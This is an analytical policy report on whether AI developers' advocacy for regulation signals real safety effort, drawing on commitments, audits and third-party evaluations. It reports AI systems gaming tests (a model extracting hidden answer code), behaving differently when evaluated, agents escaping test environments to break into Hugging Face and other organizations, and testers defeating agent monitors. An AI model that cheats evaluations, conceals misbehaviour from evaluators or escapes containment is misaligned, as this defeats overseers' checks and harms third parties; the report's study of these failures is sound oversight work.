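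Membership was not an extreme position either. The public wanted cleaner chemical companies, and joining a programme that promised them could only please it.

Many AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments, which resemble Responsible Care more closely than public policy positions do. The chemical industry's record gives an audience little reason to infer hidden effort from such commitments when nobody checks them. That record is much weaker evidence about a company that campaigns for a law its customers oppose, because neither King and Lenox nor Short and Toffel measured what companies did after taking such a stance.

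## What AI developers have advocated and what they have done

AI developers have made promises about their own conduct and campaigned over what the law should require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most instructive case. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and twelve days later it dropped its best-known safety promise.

### What Anthropic has asked for

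In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Leicht writes in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic was the only major company that did not reject the bill outright. The next year Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic says it has also advocated for New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice for AI, all of which require companies to disclose more about safety.

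The February 2026 gift went to Public First Action, a group run jointly by Republican and Democratic strategists. According to Anthropic (2026), the group supports transparency rules for frontier models, a federal law on AI, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic went beyond disclosure later that year and called for binding audits of frontier models.

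In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The only step he committed Anthropic to regardless of what its rivals did was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other steps depended on agreements among companies and governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that outside evaluation lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down.

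On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes them. Companies would assess risks before training a frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to accept audits and embedded evaluators. After a large advance in capability, they would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. Authorities could block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities.

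Whether this is an extreme position depends on the audience. It is far from what the Trump administration has wanted. The White House's March 2026 recommendations would have preempted state AI laws without requiring federal safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The public may be closer to Anthropic, which cites a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Some staff seem to like the stance too. Amodei says many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. The electoral theory applies only when the audience dislikes the position, so it could apply to the government and perhaps to investors, but hardly to these employees.

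### What the stance has cost

Anthropic described the risks of its stance in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In the filing, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying a Politico account, adds that the company listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its employees.

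These warnings concern what might happen. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who says companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators is the only consequence of the stance that the filing describes as having already occurred.

Some of that criticism was clearly a response to Anthropic's policy positions. In late 2025, David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, repeatedly attacked the company in public after it backed SB 53 and its co-founder Jack Clark spoke about using transparency to win further regulation. Leicht also mentions that Anthropic was not invited to a high-level White House event on AI. He attributes the friction partly to the company's distance from the Trump administration, which is separate from its views on regulation. At the time, he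 saw no loss of government contracts.

The most serious dispute was over the terms on which Anthropic supplies its own product. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow the use of Claude in certain offensive operations. A company that opposed all AI regulation could have insisted on the same terms. The Commerce Department also restricted exports of two Anthropic models until late June 2026, but there is no good evidence that it did so because of the company's advocacy. Anthropic's policy positions may have made both disputes worse, since a government that liked its politics might have settled them sooner, but they don't account for all the damage.

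Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action was a direct expense, but a small one. Gallagher puts the company's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year, so the gift equaled about nine hours of revenue.

Investors do not appear to have penalized the stance. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The shares rose about 7% on the day of his second essay, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

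Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In October he wrote that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, the company lost far more from the delay than from its advocacy. But the loss came from the safety effort itself, and Anthropic would have borne it even if it had said nothing about legislation.

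The Pentagon's objection doesn't fit the electoral model, because better safeguards would not have removed it. The model would fit a government buyer that chose a rival on political grounds whenever the rival and Anthropic looked equally good.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It applied one set of these safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

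Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing protections. However, Anthropic turned some future ones, such as a demanding standard for securing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them.

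Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
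- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND considers its highest standard of weight security currently impossible and expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe this led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Still, if a certain test result would make a promise very burdensome to keep, the company has a motive to interpret the test generously, which can distort the information outsiders need to check whether it kept the promise.

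People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal post published the same day, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post reports hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

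The penalty seems to have been mild. In July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described such retreats as a "moving goalpost", but still ranked Anthropic first. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. One reason may be that customers can punish a broken promise by switching only if a rival has kept a similar one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

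### Whether a position on the law binds the company

Anthropic's policy stance has lasted longer than its promise to pause. The company has supported increasingly strict rules since 2024, including after the change of February 2026. This does not show that the stance binds the company, because the stance is easier to keep. The promise would have become expensive just when a powerful model was ready to sell, whereas calling for legislation costs about the same however capable the models become.

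Anthropic's stance could bind it more firmly by helping to pass a law. SB 53 is the best test of this so far, and the result is discouraging. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, reports that Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect. The law requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it. Anthropic's framework defines levels of risk but does not bind the company to particular safeguards at each level, so the more detailed commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

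The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. A fine that small cannot by itself make an expensive safety effort worthwhile, although bad publicity from a violation might add to the deterrent.

The law Amodei proposed in November would be harder to satisfy with a superficial document, because authorities could stop a company from training or releasing a model. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Supporting such a law could commit Anthropic to more effort if it passed.

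The company says it has also taken some steps on its own. To improve security and alignment, it has delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

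This is roughly what we would expect if the stance worked as a commitment. The extra effort came after the call for a slowdown, and no law required it. But nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or can check when pretraining starts. The S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, there probably was some delay. We don't know how much safer the delay will make the next model.

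The 14-day waiting period is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would take self-improving AI to the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, and by less if researchers make progress with older models in the meantime. Six waits of 60 days, the proposed legal minimum, would add almost a year.

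Anthropic's statements to investors also limit how much commitment an audience should infer from its policy positions. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic tells investors that, apart from embedding evaluators, it will pace itself only if the rest of the industry does. In his reading, it also tells them that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own AI research, a process that Amodei wants the law to slow.

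### When rivals take the same position

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. When Amodei published his first essay a few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

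Not all political spending has matched these statements. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums to influence elections). It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and favours a single national framework that would burden the industry less. Leicht calls the group accelerationist and notes that a donation from a company's leader leaves the company some plausible deniability. OpenAI's call for national rules does not strictly contradict Brockman's spending, because a national law can replace stricter state laws as well as add to them. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed.

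Once every leading developer says it wants regulation, an audience can no longer use that general position to choose among them. In theory, the position then stops working as either a commitment or a signal. It can still benefit the public, because a law that several companies support may be more likely to pass.

Anthropic says it wants its rivals to copy it. Amodei says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice as a result. Mowshowitz cautions that candidates may cite a practice mainly because it helps them get the job. But if Amodei is right, any trust Anthropic earns by being different will last only until its rivals catch up.

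The remaining differences are in details that would be burdensome to copy, such as a long waiting period, continued liability and a delay in the company's own training. Google may be staying closer to the position that customers in a hurry prefer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The commitment theory requires a rival that does not slow down, but a quick series of releases does not prove that Google took less care over them.

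### What independent scores measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

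The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0% and Google 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Each of the top three was only one indicator apart from the next. That gap is too small to rank them with confidence, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Anthropic's greater support for regulation therefore did not come with a clearly better record on these promises.

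The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Their scores for individual companies support the lower figure. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score does not show that the promise changed what the company did. The study is still useful for comparing stances with conduct because it gives no credit for campaigning. For example, testimony to Congress alone did not earn the point for sharing information with the government.

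The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is more recent but less independent of advocacy. It covers 37 indicators in six areas. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind on a four-point scale. The index takes policy positions into account, and the institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align theirs with their stated safety commitments. Using Anthropic's overall grade to show that supporters of regulation are safer would therefore be partly circular.

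Advocacy probably does not explain all of Anthropic's lead. If the six areas counted equally and policy positions affected only one, Anthropic would need to be more than two full letter grades ahead of OpenAI in that area to account for the 0.38 gap. However, reviewers who like a company's politics might also grade it generously in other areas. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, the area closest to the testing an audience would most like to know about.

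| Developer | Policy position in late 2026 | Cost of that position | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory audits and waiting periods; states may go further | $20 million gift, official criticism | 80.0% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules; flexible limits on superintelligence | No clear cost | 83.3% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed the voluntary White House accord | No clear cost | 76.7% (Google) | C |
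| Meta | Signed the accord | No clear cost | 66.7% | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Signed the accord; Musk backed pacing | No clear cost | Made no such commitments | F |

The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so neither score can show whether any developer worked harder on safety after the September calls for a slowdown.

The Midas Project has compared particular releases with the companies' own rules. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, but did not clearly put in place the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework called for. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the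 protections applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

These are a campaign group's judgments, and the companies dispute them. The judgments suggest that companies often set aside their written rules when following them would delay a product, whatever they say about regulation. Anthropic at least weakened its rule openly and explained why, which made the change easier for outsiders to see.

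### Commitment, conviction or capture

The delay and the movement of staff are consistent with the call for a slowdown working as a commitment. But Amodei says that faster progress in AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face persuaded him to make the call. Worry about these developments would explain the extra safety work even if the call had no influence on it. To tell whether the call had an effect, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done about its next model if Amodei had not made his opinion public.

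The founders' convictions explain the order of events more simply. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and the company adopted its first safety policy before SB 53 was proposed. The founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" in the S-1, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They also keep control after the listing through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz, so new shareholders cannot easily replace them with people who care less about safety.

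One could object that people with strong convictions should not have dropped the promise to pause. The company answers that falling behind less careful developers would also be bad for safety. This is coherent, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory of the AI race predicts such behaviour from a developer that wants rules that bind everyone but does not want to slow down alone. An audience could therefore be right about the founders' sincerity and still overestimate how much safety effort they will make under competitive pressure.

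Supporting SB 53 did little to reveal those convictions either, because a careless company could write an undemanding framework and risk only a small fine. Leicht also thinks the bill would probably have passed without Anthropic, which makes the endorsement even weaker evidence.

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear to obtain rules that would serve its own interests and harm start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar charge against the November proposals. He thinks rules for developers that can afford many lawyers let established companies write the regulations and keep others out.

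Anthropic replies that effective regulation would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. Most start-ups do not build such models, so this limit addresses the complaint as it applies to them. It is less reassuring for a company that hopes to become a frontier developer, because that company would have to meet the rules as soon as it caught up.

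The individual proposals give mixed evidence of capture. Export controls on chips hurt Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm, so self-interest alone could explain its support for them. Self-interest less easily explains why the company wants to preserve its own liability for harm. A waiting period would restrain Anthropic as much as any rival, because Claude already writes most of its code, but a company in the lead might welcome a rule that slowed every pursuer equally. The thin document it wrote for SB 53 is what we would expect from a company that wanted the credit for regulation without the burden. We would not expect such a company to delay its own training unless the delay was mainly for show, and only someone with access to the company's plans could rule that out.

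## How much third-party evaluations reveal about AI developers

Since October 2026, six employees of METR have had access to Anthropic's internal systems, so a few outsiders may now be able to judge whether its safety work is genuine. Outside evaluators have usually seen far less. Evaluators' access and freedom to publish determine the reveal probability, p, which is the chance that the audience learns how good the safeguards are before it chooses a developer. In the worked example of the electoral model, extreme positions were stable only when p was between about 0.17 and 0.71.

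Nobody has measured p for AI developers. A single figure would also mislead, because outsiders know much more about some parts of safety than about others. The table gives our rough judgments for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that evaluators have examined most.

| Part of safety | How outsiders learn about it | Chance that the audience learns its true state |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of released models | Anyone can test them, and evaluators test some before release | Intermediate, but low for misbehaviour that is rare or that a model hides |
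| Dangerous capabilities | Outside tests, which the public mostly sees in summary | Intermediate, and falling as models outgrow the tests |
| Security | Public breaches and a few short stress tests | Low |
| Use of models inside the company | A handful of assessments, nearly all since early 2026 | Low, but rising |
| Money and staff | Whatever the company volunteers | Very low |

A developer can do well on one of these evaluations and still be unsafe. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little good if a thief can copy the weights and undo the training. For safety as a whole, p is therefore closer to low than to intermediate.

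### Who evaluates the models

Two government bodies test models with the developers' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute later authorized a private company, Scale AI, to test models for other developers, who could choose whether to share the results with governments. Developers are therefore likely to share good results more often than bad ones.

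The other body, the UK AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week from May 2025, using tools the public doesn't have, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and several private laboratories. It gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch.

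METR publishes the most detail about its access. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. Developers cooperated in 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' help. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

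METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Both sides understood that the approval was meant to protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of it. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

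Earlier in the year METR tried a broader approach, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it hard to shut down.

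The companies had no right to approve this report, but they could withdraw without anyone being told, and they could remove or anonymize information about themselves. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons makes the report less useful to customers. In the electoral model, information disciplines candidates because the voter compares them, but a customer who learns only that four developers share a problem has no reason to prefer one of them.

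### What became of the September promises

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

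OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
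| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
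| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators are at OpenAI for short periods, have no access to its internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the evaluation team.

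Evaluators also learn a lot from conversations with staff, and OpenAI's employees may now be more careful about what they say. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but employees who have followed the case have a reason to say less whoever is right.

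Anthropic has its own conflict of interest. Another of its evaluators is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

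The new arrangements still reveal more than the old ones. METR lists three-week attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic in March and inside OpenAI in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Before 2026, an outsider would have struggled to learn whether such systems worked.

### What current audits miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest,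 AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The paper appeared before either company let evaluators in. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's agreements give deep access to a few topics but do not provide for an assessment of the whole company.

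Brundage and colleagues object to testing models one at a time mainly because the risk also depends on the computing hardware, the software around the model and how the company makes decisions. A model can cause harm without being released. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their systems. And developers often influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published, under contracts the public rarely sees.

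Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if developers followed the paper's advice. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but less of a reason to doubt its description of current practice, which does not make evaluators look good.

The paper's list of what auditors should see includes how a company allocates its computing power, which comes closer than the other proposals to measuring the hidden effort in the electoral model. None of OpenAI's four agreements is about spending or headcount. METR's staff at Anthropic may come across such figures, but the published terms don't require them to report how much the company spends on safety. An audience must therefore infer effort from results, as the voter does in the model.

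### Why the results are noisy

METR usually summarizes a model's abilities by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, which made the figure almost meaningless. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

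| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Running the same tests again would not settle which row is right, because the rows reflect different views of what the test should measure. A model that cheats shows considerable skill at something without showing that it can do the task. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other test results, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

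METR also saw the model reason about its evaluation. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a clean result can mean either that the safeguards are good or that the model hides its misbehaviour well. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. This complicates the theory, in which better safety work leads to better verdicts. A developer has less reason to remove the last visible faults if evaluators may take their absence as a bad sign.

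Dangerous capabilities are becoming harder to measure because models now pass the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could automate research. Because the models had saturated the older autonomy tests, the assessment of their capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR had read passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader without that access would have found it much harder to judge how strong the evidence was.

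Evaluations of biological weapons risk have similar problems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret the reported results only for multiple-choice and other automatically graded questions. These made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a more recent outside assessment of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, estimated that the human participants in one task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for its more severe category of chemical and biological risk since at least May.

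Even the developer may not know how good its safeguards are before it uses a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company then suspended access. This weakens the signalling theories, which assume that a careful developer knows it is careful.

We can see how noise affects the commitment in the electoral model by keeping the earlier example (α = 1.5, Δ = 0.1, p = 0.4) but making the press's report on each platform wrong one time in ten. If both candidates stand at the centre, each makes a fifth less effort than when reports are perfect, and expected quality falls from 0.133 to 0.107. If one of them moves to an extreme, his expected quality is 0.213, down from 0.249. The moderate stops making any effort, because the voter expects nothing from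 him and would dismiss a good report about him as a mistake.

The extremist keeps its advantage, although everyone puts in less effort. With noisy tests, moving away from a rival at the center is worthwhile when p is between about 0.19 and 0.70, compared with 0.17 and 0.63 when reports are perfect. Noisy tests are therefore a reason to expect less safety effort from all AI developers, but not to expect them to avoid extreme positions.

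### What the security incidents revealed

The public learned more about some safeguards from accidents in 2026 than from evaluations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

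Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three similar incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organizations. So the two developers with the most outside evaluation both had agents that broke out of tests, even though one had campaigned for regulation much longer than the other. We can't tell from the number of incidents which company was more careful, because they ran different tests and may have searched their records differently.

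OpenAI's most serious incident came to light through its victim, while Anthropic found its own when it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that never searched its transcripts, or searched them and published nothing, would have a cleaner public record than either company. So the absence of reported incidents at another company is weak evidence that its safeguards are better.

OpenAI's case also allows a rare comparison between what a company tells the public and what it tells an authority with legal powers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation that included a subpoena. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If this is right, OpenAI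 had told the public about roughly a third of the incidents it knew of.

The court has not tested these claims, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not separately confirmed attacks. The ratio is not an estimate of p, since it leaves out incidents OpenAI never noticed and includes minor ones customers might not care about. Still, it suggests that a subpoena can reveal a good deal that voluntary disclosure does not.

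OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attorney general had said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but this suit names only OpenAI. OpenAI's incident was larger and attracted more attention, which is enough to explain the difference, so the suit is not evidence that Anthropic's support for regulation protected it.

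Outsiders who investigate after an accident also have to work quickly. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Rules that could raise the reveal probability

The White House Accord of September 2026 encourages signatories to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. Nobody can enforce this, and each company chooses its own auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The Accord may have helped bring about these agreements. But Altman had made a stronger commitment more than two weeks before the Accord existed, and Mowshowitz suspects that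 OpenAI cited the Accord as a way to retreat from it.

State law may do more. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California has adopted laws on AI auditors. Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw quietly if the findings looked bad, and a legal duty removes that option. But it will raise p only to the extent that auditors can see non-public information and publish their conclusions. If the law accepts an AAL-1 audit, customers may learn little that evaluators don't already tell them.

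Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will shop for favourable auditors. They propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States. Even with these measures, auditors could look and warn but not stop anything, a limit that Rosenbacke and colleagues identify for independent evaluators. In this report's models, a warning is enough, provided that customers or governments act on it.

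### What the theory predicts if audits change

What follows is prediction from the models, not evidence about what developers have done.

If audits become thorough, the commitment theory predicts that developers will give up positions their audience dislikes. In the worked example, a candidate gains nothing by moving away from a centrist rival's position once p passes 0.63, because the votes he loses when the voter is informed then outweigh those he gains from her trust when she is not. Signalling theory also predicts fewer costly stances, since a careful developer can wait for a good verdict. If the audits are good but still make mistakes, developers with middling safeguards may go on signalling after the best have stopped. Companies that campaign for rules to burden their rivals, or because their leaders believe in the rules, have no reason to stop. An unpopular stance that survived thorough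 audits would therefore be more likely to reflect conviction or rivalry than commitment.

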